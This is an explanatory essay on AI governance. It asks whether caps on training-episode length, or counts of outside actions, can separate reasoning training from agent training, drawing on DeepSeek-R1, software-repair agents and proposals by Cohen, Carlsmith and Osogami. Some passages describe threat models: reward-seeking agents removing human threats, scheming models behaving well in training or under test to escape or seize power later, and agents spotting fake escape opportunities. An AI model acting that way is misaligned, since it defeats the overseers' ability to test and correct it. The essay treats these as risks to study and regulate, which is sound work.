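# Can a limit on training episode length tell long reasoning from agent training?

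## Two kinds of long training episode

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it attempt a task, giving the attempt a numerical score, and making the system more likely to repeat whatever scored well. With a language model, the attempt is a piece of text. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the score, is called an episode or a rollout. Episodes can be very long in two different ways. Some models write tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before they give an answer. Others work through a task in dozens of small steps, running a command, reading the result and deciding what to run next.

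Some proposals for governing AI would let developers keep building tools but forbid general autonomous agents. To enforce such a rule, an inspector would need to recognise agent training from the outside. Episode length could help because developers already set limits on it as numbers in a training run's configuration.

### The training loop

The training software gives the model a prompt. The model writes a response one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different responses. A grader gives the response a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the process repeats with new prompts.

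One widely used algorithm for that last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a question sixteen times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. All the tokens in a response get the same advantage because the formula doesn't identify which of them mattered. If all sixteen answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

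### One answer, one grade

The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes part of the model's response to one of the problems, which was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x when a > 1.

The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root and squares again to get x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Squaring is valid, but it can introduce roots that do not satisfy the original equation. Here only one of the four roots does, and the answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The model then writes "Wait, wait" and goes back to the original equation. It reconsiders by generating more text, without anything outside the model prompting the change.

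When the response ends, a rule compares the final answer with the known one. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required tags, but placed no constraint on the reasoning. Each training step covered 32 questions with 16 responses each, for a total of about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens and raised the cap to 65,536 after step 8,200. Over the run, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

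An attempt like this is a reasoning episode because the model writes, finishes, and gets a grade, with no reply from outside along the way. Competition programming works the same way. Outside software can compile the model's program and run it on test cases, but only after the model has stopped writing. The results go into the reward, and the model never reads them. Training becomes agentic when the model sees the test results and gets to try again.

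### A repair in many turns

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a model on bug reports from public code repositories. One report concerns DeepChem, a Python library for chemistry. A user builds a dataset of ten rows, deletes one, saves the result and checks the dataset's shape, which still shows ten rows. The reference fix adds a single line, and most of the work is finding where that line belongs.

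The model starts with the bug report and a terminal, and has not yet seen the code. In each turn it writes some reasoning and exactly one command. The terminal runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next one. The steps recommended in its instructions are to explore the repository, write a script that reproduces the bug, edit the source, rerun the script, and enter a submit command when finished. A test suite then runs on the patched code, and the reward is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails. For DeepChem, the test builds the ten-row dataset, deletes a row and checks that nine remain.

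A demonstration in the same paper shows the pattern on a smaller bug, in a script that should print the first ten prime numbers. The agent creates a file, pastes the script in, runs it, and gets back a list that includes 4, 6, 8 and 9. It corrects the upper bound of a loop, runs the script again, gets the right list and submits. The demonstration contains six commands and five replies. The agent found the mistake from the output of a program it had run, whereas the model in the algebra problem reconsidered based on its own text.

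This is an agentic episode because the model acts, sees the result and acts again over several turns before anyone grades it. Golubev and colleagues sampled ten such episodes per bug and updated the model with DAPO, an extension of GRPO that uses the same group comparison. An inspector who looked only at the training algorithm would therefore have trouble telling this run from DeepSeek's. Knowing the subject matter would not be enough either, because reasoning episodes can also involve software repair. Golubev and colleagues describe an earlier system, SWE-RL, whose developers trained the model to repair software by writing the complete patch in one pass.

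### The two formal descriptions

Researchers describe both kinds of training as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model whose main parts are the states a system can be in, the actions available, a rule that gives the next state, and a reward.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out the token-level version, in which the state is the prompt plus every token so far and the action is the next token. The next state is just the old state with that token added to the end. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a more recent paper on estimating the value of such states, adds that the transition has probability 1, the reward is zero until the response ends, and the response ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches the maximum length. Five thousand tokens into the algebra problem, the state is the problem and those five thousand tokens of working, so the text alone is enough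 to tell where the episode stands.

In the turn-level version the action is a whole response, and an environment replies. Golubev and colleagues write this as a partially observable process, meaning that the true state exists but the model sees only pieces of it. For software repair the pieces are:

- the hidden state zₜ: the file system, the source code and the running processes;
- the action aₜ: a command, together with any reasoning the model writes before it;
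- the observation oₜ: what the last command printed, including error messages;
- the history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), which begins with the bug report and is all the model has to go on.

Twenty turns into the DeepChem repair, someone with the full transcript may still not know what is in a file the model never opened.

The token-level description also applies within each turn of an agentic episode, because a command is itself a string of tokens. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the history and on the tokens before it. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model begins each turn by writing a chain of thought, then an action, and the environment executes the action and returns a new observation. So every turn of an agentic episode contains a stretch of writing much like the algebra, but without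 the grade. Conversely, Golubev and colleagues call the token-level view a "degenerate case" of multi-turn interaction, one where the environment gives no feedback.

The number of steps in an episode therefore depends on what counts as a step. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on a training algorithm, notes that researchers model a single answer either token by token or as one action that ends the episode. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does the latter, giving single-response training a horizon of one step. Steps in multi-turn episodes can also be counted in either way. *ArCHer* (2024), a paper on training dialogue agents, constructs a token-by-token process equivalent to one in which each utterance is an action. Since a 30,000-token answer can count as one step or 30,000, a rule that capped steps would need to define a step.

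This relabelling doesn't change whether anything outside the model's own text contributes to what the model reads next. Zhang and colleagues draw roughly this line, separating text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, from actions, which either fetch new information or change something. They also describe agent environments as uncertain, meaning that the same action can lead to different results, but uncertainty is a worse marker. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) and *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) are both plainly about training agents, yet both assume in their formal set-ups that the environment responds deterministically.

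### Four things "episode length" can mean

The obvious measure of episode length is tokens. They are easy to count, and the response cap already limits them in ordinary reasoning training. For agents, whoever sets a token threshold also has to decide whether to count text from the environment, which makes up much of an agentic episode. A single command can print thousands of tokens of test output that the model reads but did not write. Wang and Ammanabrolu exclude such text when they compute the update, although it still takes up room in the model's context.

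The number of interactions is a separate measure. It counts how many times in an episode something outside the model responds to what the model did. The algebra problem has zero interactions and the prime-number repair has five. Agent developers already use units like this. Golubev and colleagues capped their episodes at 40 turns in the first stage of training and 80 in the second. They also replaced DAPO's penalty for too many tokens with a penalty for too many steps. The penalty begins at ten steps and rises linearly to one point at the cap, so with a cap of 40, an episode of 25 steps loses half a point. Xi and colleagues also limit interactions, allowing few at the start of training and more later.

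Episode length can be measured in elapsed time. For a reasoning episode, this is almost entirely the time the model spends generating text. For an agentic episode, it also includes the time taken by every command the model runs, and a slow test suite can take minutes while adding only a dozen tokens. This caused a practical problem for Golubev and colleagues, because each round of their training had to wait for the slowest episode to finish. Elapsed time also depends on the hardware, so the same episode takes less time on faster chips.

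The last measure, the reward horizon, is how far into the future an action's consequences can still affect the training reward. In both worked examples, it extends to the end of the episode and no further. The decision to square both sides can lower a grade given thousands of tokens later, and a bad edit in the third turn stays in the file until the tests run. The reward for the repair does not depend on whether DeepChem still works a month later.

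Developers can shorten the reward horizon without changing the number of turns. They usually do this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. The effect depends on whether a step is a turn or a token. At γ = 0.99 per turn, a reward forty turns away keeps about 67% of its weight. At γ = 0.99 per token, a reward 30,000 tokens away keeps practically none, and *Hista and Numca* sets γ to 1. If a developer scored each turn of a forty-turn episode separately and set γ to 0, the episode would still have forty turns but a reward horizon of one. A short episode can also have a long horizon. For example, a model could write a one-line forecast of next year's wheat price, which the grader waits a year to score. That episode has a handful of tokens, no interactions before the grade, and a very long horizon.

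### How the measures disagree

Training episodes on software tasks need not be long. Golubev and colleagues allowed 131,000 tokens for software repairs by the second stage. Wang and Ammanabrolu also trained a model on software tasks, but their most generous setting allowed 40 tool calls (requests by the model that outside software executes) and about 6,000 tokens. The model's success rate still rose from 4% to 22%.

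| | Mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* | Software, Wang and Ammanabrolu | Software, Golubev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 32,768, later 65,536 | about 6,000 | about 65,000, later 131,000 |
| Interaction limit | none possible | 40 tool calls | 40 turns, later 80 |
| Elapsed time | writing | writing and running commands | writing and running commands |
| What the reward depends on | the text of the answer | the state of the code at the end | the state of the code at the end |

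The mathematics run allows episodes at least five times as long as the smaller software run in tokens, but the software run allows forty interactions and the mathematics run allows none. Either kind of episode can take more time. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second. A 30,000-token mathematics answer takes ten minutes. A 6,000-token software repair takes two minutes to write, but 22 minutes in all if it includes five runs of a four-minute test suite. If the test suite finishes in seconds, the mathematics answer takes longer. The reward horizon also depends on the unit. It is longer for mathematics in tokens (30,000 against 6,000) and longer for software in turns (forty against one).

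Mathematics and coding training also produce long episodes, so a limit on episode length aimed at agents may catch them too. A threshold of 10,000 tokens, for example, would catch DeepSeek's mathematics run but not Wang and Ammanabrolu's agents, despite their forty tool calls. Length separates typical cases better. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey by a single independent researcher, puts software-repair episodes at 100,000 tokens and up and competition mathematics at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. But those ranges are broad, and a developer under a legal limit would have a strong incentive to look for atypical cases.

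Some hold that a limit on the length of training episodes is worth having even if it is crude. Others would limit the number of outside actions instead of tokens, which would let a reasoning episode run to any length. A third group rejects length limits altogether, arguing that a model trained only to reason may already have acquired much of what makes a capable agent.

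## The case for limiting how long training episodes may be

The case for a length limit begins with AI systems that plan far ahead. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a policy article in *Science* whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, calls them long-term planning agents. The host of the Center for AI Policy Podcast read out the definition when he interviewed Michael Cohen, the lead author, in September 2024. An algorithm is a long-term planning agent if its developers designed it to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better "over a long time horizon". The definition gives no number, so "long" could mean an hour, a year or a count of steps.

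The central example is a reinforcement learning agent trained on a long horizon. Cohen sums up the danger in two premises: a very advanced agent of this kind will be very good at getting reward, and truly maximizing reward requires removing threats to it. People who can withhold the reward are such a threat. The full argument also assumes that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, that it can't rule out tampering with the source of its reward as a worthwhile strategy, and that a takeover is possible. Cohen grants that some long-term planning agents would be harmless, or even "magnificent", but he thinks nobody knows how to build those on purpose.

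The time horizon matters because taking control requires effort now and brings benefits later. A system that optimizes only for the next five minutes of reward has little to gain from it.

Regulators usually test doubtful products, but to learn whether an agent would escape if it could, testers have to offer it a chance to escape. A real chance may lead to disaster, while a capable agent may recognize a fake one and behave well until someone deploys it. A press summary of the article, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), calls such testing "either dangerous or uninformative" for a sufficiently capable agent. Cohen adds that years of successful tests on agents that can't recognize a fake chance would reveal nothing about the first agent that can. The argument applies only to very capable agents, and in April 2024 the authors did not believe any existing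 system had existentially dangerous capabilities.

Cohen and colleagues would forbid developers to build the agent because nobody could safely examine it once it was finished. They also propose mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build one. These rules apply before and during training, so details of a training run, such as episode length, matter to a regulator. Cohen expects the rule to stop some systems that would have been safe. He accepts this because he doubts that anyone can draw a very tight boundary and thinks it too risky to wait until someone does.

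Under such a limit, developers could still build what Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls "Tool AI". He defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Tool AI can be extremely capable as long as it avoids the full combination and stays under human control. A very capable but narrow system could qualify, and so could a general one that needs constant human oversight. Aguirre counts long-range planning as part of autonomy, so a limit on training for it would, at least in principle, leave generality and intelligence unaffected.

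### The horizon as a design choice

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper, brought the horizon to policymakers' attention before today's language-model agents existed. It lists "scoping the horizon" as one of four design choices that create risks in reinforcement learning, and uses a self-driving car as an example. If the car plans too short a distance ahead, it may learn to slam on the brakes just before each stop sign. If it plans too far ahead, it may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a congested junction miles away.

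They conclude that a longer or shorter horizon is "not inherently good or bad". They want developers to document the horizon they chose and the set-ups they rejected, so that outside regulators can check the choice. They also want more oversight for broader horizons. This supports making developers disclose the horizon more than it supports a cap, since the car with the short horizon is dangerous too.

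*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) makes the idea more precise. The report asks whether an AI might perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. He defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action over which training can punish a model for ignoring the consequences. This is the reward horizon measured in calendar time. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, because no update to the weights depended on anything later. It may be much shorter. If a model is rewarded for the number of gold coins it collects in ten minutes, the incentivized episode could be those ten minutes.

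Carlsmith warns that training with short episodes can still produce a model whose goals extend beyond the episode. A model with the goal "get as many coins as possible over all time" may earn just as much reward in ten minutes as one with the goal "get as many coins as possible in ten minutes", in which case the reward doesn't directly favor the shorter goal. He also imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem but may still care about the problem afterwards. If it spends the five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it loses reward, so training does discourage a long-term goal when pursuing it lowers reward within the episode. Developers can strengthen this effect by offering the model fewer coins now for more coins later and training it to refuse. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Afterwards,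 a scheming model could refuse the offer to look safe.

Another difficulty is that developers may call something an episode without making it the incentivized episode. In an example Carlsmith takes from Krueger and colleagues (2020), each day counts as an episode, and an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If yesterday's agent was generous, today's agent gets 10 points if it is generous too and 11 if it is selfish. If yesterday's agent was selfish, today's agent gets 0 points if it is generous and 1 if it is selfish. Selfishness always earns one more point within the day, and a simple policy-gradient algorithm learns to be selfish.

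With the right settings, though, another algorithm, Q-learning, learned to cooperate almost 90% of the time. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. If generous days mostly follow generous days and selfish days mostly follow selfish days, the average reward is close to 10 for generosity and close to 1 for selfishness. The algorithm can therefore come to favour generosity even though it ignores later days' rewards. An inspector would find one-day episodes in both training runs.

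### From planning to a token limit

The argument for a length limit combines these ideas:

1. Sufficiently capable long-term planning agents would have reason to escape human control, and nobody could safely test for it.
2. Governments should therefore stop developers from training such agents.
3. Training directly pushes a model to plan ahead only as far as the reward horizon reaches, and a longer horizon makes goals that reach past it somewhat more likely.
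4. Governments should therefore limit the reward horizon.
5. Inspectors can read a token limit in a training configuration more easily than they can work out a reward horizon, so the legal limit should be on tokens.

The last step replaces the reward horizon with a token count, which nobody cited above proposes. Cohen, asked by the podcast's host how best to draw the boundary, suggested a list of dangerous capabilities and estimates of the resources and training regime needed to produce them, with computing power as a crude measure. Aguirre's hard caps also apply to computing power. Carlsmith says only that training on shorter-horizon tasks may reduce the risk. Other proposals target agents more directly. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and controlling agency itself, and *Position* (2025) proposes regulating sequences of autonomous actions.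 No law or treaty draft appears to set a numeric limit on the tokens or steps in a training episode.

Developers already limit episode length for other reasons. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) capped training attempts for its software-repair agents at 65,536 tokens of context and 60 turns, mainly to control the cost of collecting several attempts per task. Limits can also shape what the model learns. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a method called ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a cutoff and tightens the cutoff each round so that the model learns to compress its reasoning.

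There is some evidence that a tight enough cap would hold agents back. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) trained separate models with fixed limits of between 10 and 80 interactions. On AppWorld, a benchmark whose tasks involve coordinating several apps, the reward of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 to about 60% with a limit of 30. Longer limits stopped helping beyond a certain point, which depended on the benchmark, so a limit of 80 would have made little difference to this agent. But these are limits on interactions, and a token threshold might not have the same effect.

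A law that limited only training also wouldn't stop anyone from running the finished model for longer. The software-repair agents had 60 turns in training but up to 150 in evaluation, with twice as much context. The developers gave them the longer budget so they would have room to read, verify and submit.

### Testing the token count on a proof

Suppose a model spends ten minutes writing a 30,000-token mathematical proof. The model affects nothing outside the text, and its reward doesn't depend on anything that happens after the proof is graded.

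A 200-token advertisement that developers reward by the next month's sales is the opposite case, much like the wheat-price forecast. It is 150 times shorter than the proof, but its incentivized episode is more than 4,000 times longer. A token threshold of 10,000 would forbid the proof and allow the advertisement, when it should do the reverse if the aim is to stop developers from rewarding long-term planning.

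Counting steps wouldn't solve this problem either. *Agent Design Space*, a textbook section, measures how far an agent plans in "stages", and gives the example of a doctor who plans a test and then a treatment. That plan has two stages but could take months.

Carlsmith raises the related problem that a model may track time in tokens, simulated steps or clicks, while his incentivized episode is measured in calendar time. A user might wait a day before replying, which adds a day of calendar time but no tokens. A model trained under a token threshold could learn to finish within 10,000 tokens without learning how many days that should take. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes goals that outlast the episode more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it is limited to some amount of calendar time.

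Cohen's own design for a safer agent, Boxed Myopic AI, relies on the order of events rather than on short text. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent might predict accurately how its advice will affect the world outside, but those effects can't change its reward, however long the two of them talk. Much the same is true of a proof if the checker grades it before anyone uses it.

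Supporters of a token limit can reasonably reply that long private reasoning may contain planning. Cohen and colleagues define a long-term planning agent by the plans it produces and prefers, whether or not it carries them out. A model could write a ten-year strategy for a company in a single response, without any tool calls. Cohen and colleagues would exempt systems that purely imitate people, but reinforcement learning on long reasoning moves a model away from pure imitation. On this view, a token limit should cover reasoning models.

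Carlsmith's work suggests another reason to restrict reasoning. A scheming model has extra thinking to do, because it has to work out that good behaviour now will serve its long-term goal and watch for chances to escape. He suggests that developers could put models under more time pressure so that this extra thinking hurts their performance more, which would favour models that don't scheme. For a model that reasons in text, a token limit is a natural way to apply that pressure. The token count would then measure the amount of thinking, which is what developers want to limit, instead of standing in for the reward horizon.

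But this is a different argument, and it has its own drawbacks. A tight token limit would restrict a model that thinks for a long time about algebra as well as one that thinks for a long time about escape, although rewarding correct proofs doesn't directly encourage thinking about escape. The limit also fits poorly with Aguirre's proposal, which has room for extremely capable tools. Carlsmith suggests making models rely on written reasoning that people can read, and a tight limit would leave them less of it to read. Someone could accept these drawbacks for the sake of safety, but they would then be arguing for limits on reasoning training as well as agent training.

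### Whether short-horizon training is safer

Even if inspectors could measure the reward horizon perfectly, limiting it would help only if models trained on short horizons are safer. Carlsmith thinks they are, to some extent. A model trained on month-long episodes, and seeking reward within them, would have a reason to join an attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt would pay off within the month. It would also get more practice at thinking about distant consequences, which a schemer could use. Neither a five-minute episode nor a month-long one rewards plans for the year five trillion, but Carlsmith suspects that a model trained to care about a year is more likely than one trained to care about five minutes to go on to care about the indefinite future. He admits that he can't clearly justify this.

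The main objection is that short-horizon systems may not be able to do the most important work. Carlsmith associates this view with the AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In one version, keeping the world safe from dangerous AI will require a task so large and long-term that only a powerful AI with long-term goals could perform it.

Carlsmith answers with the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. They ask an AI for a plan, and then for the next step each time circumstances change. The AI cares only about the immediate grade for each suggestion. If the person can recognise good suggestions, even without being able to come up with them, the AI's best way to earn high grades may be to give advice that works. The person could then reach a goal a year away with help from an AI that cares only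 about its next grade.

This depends on the person being a good judge, since a poor judge may end up with plans that look good but fail. Carlsmith also concedes that someone could fairly easily turn such a system into a dangerous long-term planner, and that training long-horizon agents directly may work better. Cohen thinks developers could build his boxed agent, but concedes that cutting it off from the outside world would make it inconvenient for some economic uses.

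A length limit could also encourage developers to use short episodes to train models to pursue long-term goals, a practice that worries Carlsmith. A developer who wants a model to maximize a company's profit over the next year can't wait a year to grade each attempt, and may instead grade short pieces of work by how much profit they seem likely to bring. Every episode would then be short enough to pass an inspection.

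AI companies already do something like grading short episodes on predicted long-term outcomes when they train models to be harmless. The conversations they grade are short, but they want the model to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. Carlsmith expects such predictions to be a noisier guide than real outcomes. An evaluator may see that a decision will make a company successful in three years but miss the harm it will do to everyone else. This makes it harder for the evaluator to tell which long-term goal the model is learning, and raises the risk of instilling a dangerous one by accident. Developers already have a practical reason to train on predictions, because waiting for real outcomes is slow, and a strict limit on episode length would give them a legal reason too.

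## The case for counting outside actions instead of tokens

A legal limit could count how often a model acts on something outside its own text, instead of counting tokens. A 30,000-token proof would then count as zero actions, and a software repair that took forty commands would count as forty.

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) argues in detail for a limit of this kind. He proposes that governments regulate advanced agents by how far they operate without human intervention, however they were built. He shares the worry of Cohen and colleagues that long-term planning agents could escape human control and that nobody could safely test for this. But he finds only one specific measure in their article, the amount of computation used to train a model, and thinks it misses much of the danger.

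### Why computation is not enough

Training compute is a fairly good guide to what ordinary language models can do, because most of them share one architecture and differ mainly in size and training data. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

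An agent can also get much of its ability from inference compute, the computation it performs after training, such as searching through possible plans before it acts. Two agents built on the same model have the same training compute, even if one acts immediately and the other compares a thousand plans first.

Regulators could measure inference compute as well, but Osogami sees several problems with that. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute, and the growth depends heavily on the task and the model. Several people can also run copies of the same agent without knowing about each other. Because the search is partly random, running more copies raises both the chance that one solves the task and the chance that one finds a harmful loophole, even if no single copy uses much computation. It is often unclear where a run ends, since an agent can store its results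 for another run to use. Finally, an agent that keeps learning can find a good plan through a long search and then train its model to produce that plan in one step, which gives it the same ability for a fraction of the computation.

Osogami would keep compute thresholds as one part of a wider system. His objections to them also apply to a token threshold, which roughly limits inference compute per episode. A model that now solves a problem in 2,000 tokens instead of 20,000 is no less capable than before.

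### From T − 1 actions to T

In much research on safe reinforcement learning, researchers mark certain states of the environment as unsafe and train the agent to avoid them. Osogami doubts that this can work for catastrophic risks, because nobody can observe the full state of the world or list in advance the conditions that would lead to disaster. Actions are easier to monitor because developers decide which ones an agent can take, and software can log each one.

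Osogami's rule uses two levels of safety. A sequence of actions is "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, whatever the starting conditions, sequences of T actions become acceptable, and agents may take T actions in a row on their own. Suppose agents have worked for a year with a limit of ten actions and shown no sign of danger. A regulator could then allow eleven, watch for another year, and consider twelve. At that pace, going from ten actions to forty would take thirty years. Osogami doesn't specify how long each trial should last, but he says he intends to slow the growth of autonomy.

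An appendix gives the reasoning in mathematical form. A sequence z is acceptable if g(z) ≤ 0, where g is an unknown function. Osogami assumes that the values of g for any two sequences differ by no more than d, the distance between the sequences. If a known sequence has g ≤ −ε, any sequence within a distance of ε has g ≤ −ε + ε = 0, so it is acceptable. In one of his examples, the known sequences have up to 1,000 actions, d is the difference in length and ε is 1, so the rule permits 1,001 actions.

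The evidence has to be very strong for this to work. An agent with twenty possible actions can combine them into about ten trillion sequences of length ten, so any trial covers a tiny sample. Osogami also defines a strongly acceptable sequence as one whose close neighbours are all acceptable, so calling ten-action sequences strongly acceptable implies that no eleventh action would be dangerous. A record of ten-action runs that ended well doesn't establish that, because an agent might spend ten actions on harmless-looking preparation and do the damage with the eleventh. Osogami assumes that safe sequences leave the world in a safe state, and says that only empirical study can check this assumption.

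Osogami warns that an agent could behave well until some date after its developers have deployed it, in which case good behaviour over T − 1 actions would be misleading evidence. The limit would still restrict how much such an agent could do before it had to stop, whatever its intentions. Osogami also claims that the set of dangerous sequences grows as agents can take more actions, though not every longer sequence is more dangerous.

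### What a developer would submit

Under one version of the proposal, a developer or deployer would give the regulator a description of every action the agent may take on its own, the maximum number of actions before a person must intervene, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The developer would also have to explain how it counts actions. The regulator would use this information to decide whether to allow deployment. An agent that reached its limit before finishing its task could consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

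Osogami leaves open which actions to count. The simplest choice is all of them, but he suggests counting only those with tangible effects, such as calls to other software or interactions with physical systems and people. Generating a single token, or updating an internal state while reasoning, may be "too fine-grained" to matter for existential risk. If only actions with tangible effects count, a long proof is not a long sequence of actions, and the limit would not restrict how much a model thinks between actions.

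When several agents work together, Osogami would count the actions across their whole network, so that a developer couldn't stay under the limit by passing a task from one agent to another. He has no solution for agents that happen to work towards the same result without communicating.

### Applying the rule to training

Osogami's limit governs agents in operation. It would have to change in several ways to govern training.

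When an agent is deployed, the count covers the actions it takes before a person has to step in. During training, there is usually nobody to step in. Software responds to the model's actions, and a grader scores the result. A training limit would therefore have to cover every interaction after the prompt and before the reward.

An agent in operation can do damage with each action, whereas developers normally train agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by the team that built the software agent ROME, describes a system that gives each task its own sandbox and restricts its network access. A forty-action episode in such a sandbox may be harmless, and the greater concern is what the model learns from it and later does elsewhere.

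This weakens the step from T − 1 to T. Sandbox logs can show that shorter episodes caused no harm, but the regulator needs to know whether models trained on them are safe in use. A trained model can also complete tasks longer than those it was trained on. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a small model on four-step text-adventure quests, and its success rate on eight-step quests in a larger world rose from 1% to 12%. That rate is still low, but the increase is another reason why a cap on training can't replace a cap on operation.

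A limit on training has a practical advantage, because far fewer organisations train advanced models than use them. Osogami suggests that an agent in use could count its own actions and shut down at the cap, but anyone with a copy of the model and control of the surrounding software could remove that counter. He accepts that malicious users will find loopholes and relies on legal penalties to deter them. An inspector at the developer's site could check the training limit before the model reached any user.

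### The records that training software keeps

Developers already need to know where one action ends and the next begins, for reasons unrelated to regulation. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R1*, describe a training framework that stores an agentic episode as a list of steps, each with five parts:

(observation, action, environment feedback, reward, next observation)

The prime-number repair described earlier would produce six records, one for each command, and the first five would each contain a reply that the model then read. A mathematics answer with no tools would produce one record. An inspector could count the interactions from the replies, without reading any of the reasoning.

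Cheng and colleagues chose this format partly because agents don't always see their full history. The environment can summarise or omit earlier steps before the model takes its next action. An agent could therefore take a hundred steps without its context ever growing long. A limit on context length would miss most of what the agent did, even though the list of steps would still contain all hundred.

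ROME's developers use a similar unit. They divide each episode into "interaction chunks", which run from one interaction with the environment to the next and usually end in a tool call. A chunk might contain some reasoning, a command and the signal to execute it. Like Osogami, they say they avoid tokens because most tokens have no effect outside the model.

Chunks also avoid the vanishing rewards that come from discounting at every token. *Let It Flow* discounts once per chunk, so every token in a chunk gets the same weight, and a chunk five places from the end is discounted five times, however many tokens lie between. On a small subset of the training tasks, training by chunks was more stable than the team's baseline and led to higher success rates. Developers have thus found it useful to train with the same unit that a regulator would want to count.

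They also use chunks to build up long tasks gradually. In a method called Sequential Rollback, the software takes a successful run, replays all but its last chunk and lets the model finish. Once the model can do that, the software replays one chunk fewer. On one hard task, the model failed every attempt from the beginning but eventually learned the task this way. The method resembles Osogami's limit in that the trained stretch grows one action at a time, but its purpose is to make training easier, and nobody pauses to check for safety. The team later favoured starting from several points in parallel, which was more efficient. Both methods complicate the count. If the software replays 29 chunks and the model adds one, the episode contains 30 actions but the model has taken only one of them, so a regulator would need to ask for both numbers.

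Cheng and colleagues list two frameworks, veRL and slime, that treat an episode as a sequence of tokens instead of storing steps. Even in these frameworks, outside text can usually be identified, because developers don't want to train a model to imitate its tools. *Agentic RL* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, says the update should use the tokens that the model produced and ignore the tool's response. The software does this with a loss mask, a list of ones and zeros alongside the tokens. In *Agent Loop*, veRL's documentation for multi-turn training, the mask is one for tokens from the model and zero for tokens from a tool.

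For a mathematics answer written in one go, the mask is all ones. For the prime-number repair, it has six runs of ones separated by five runs of zeros. The number of runs of zeros is the number of interactions, and the proportion of zeros is the share of the episode that came from outside.

However, an inspector can't assume that every zero marks outside text. Long-running agents sometimes replace dozens of old turns with a summary. Hugging Face recommends masking everything up to the last such edit, including text the model wrote, which can leave only a few hundred of an episode's tens of thousands of tokens for training. ROME's developers also mask chunks that the model wrote if the generation and training software assign them very different probabilities. It would be safer to require a separate label for each token's source. The training loop can easily add this label when it adds text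 to the episode, because the source is available at that point.

### A declaration form

Suppose a regulator asked developers to declare four things about each training run. The table below shows the declarations for two runs. The mathematics run is hypothetical and uses DeepSeek's initial cap. The software run uses the most generous limits in Wang and Ammanabrolu's experiments. Its figures rest on the assumptions that an episode uses all 40 tool calls, that replies average 90 tokens, and that the agent has three ordinary programming tools. Outside text therefore makes up 3,600 of the 6,000 tokens.

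| | Mathematics run | Software-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Response cap for the whole episode | 32,768 tokens | 6,000 tokens |
| Maximum turns | 1 | 40, with one tool call each |
| Share of tokens from outside, after the prompt | 0% | 60% |
| Tools offered | none | file viewer, editor, test runner |

The response cap again points the wrong way, while the maximum number of turns separates the runs cleanly.

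The other two fields are mainly useful as checks. If a developer declared one turn but the logs were 60% outside text, the developer would have filled in the form wrongly. The share of outside text would make a poor limit, because forty one-token replies would be less than 1% of a 6,000-token episode. A list of tools could also mislead, because a model that practises negotiation with a simulated customer may have no tools even though the customer replies at every turn. Conversely, Cheng and colleagues gave a model a code sandbox for grade-school arithmetic, so a run on mathematics can also have many turns.

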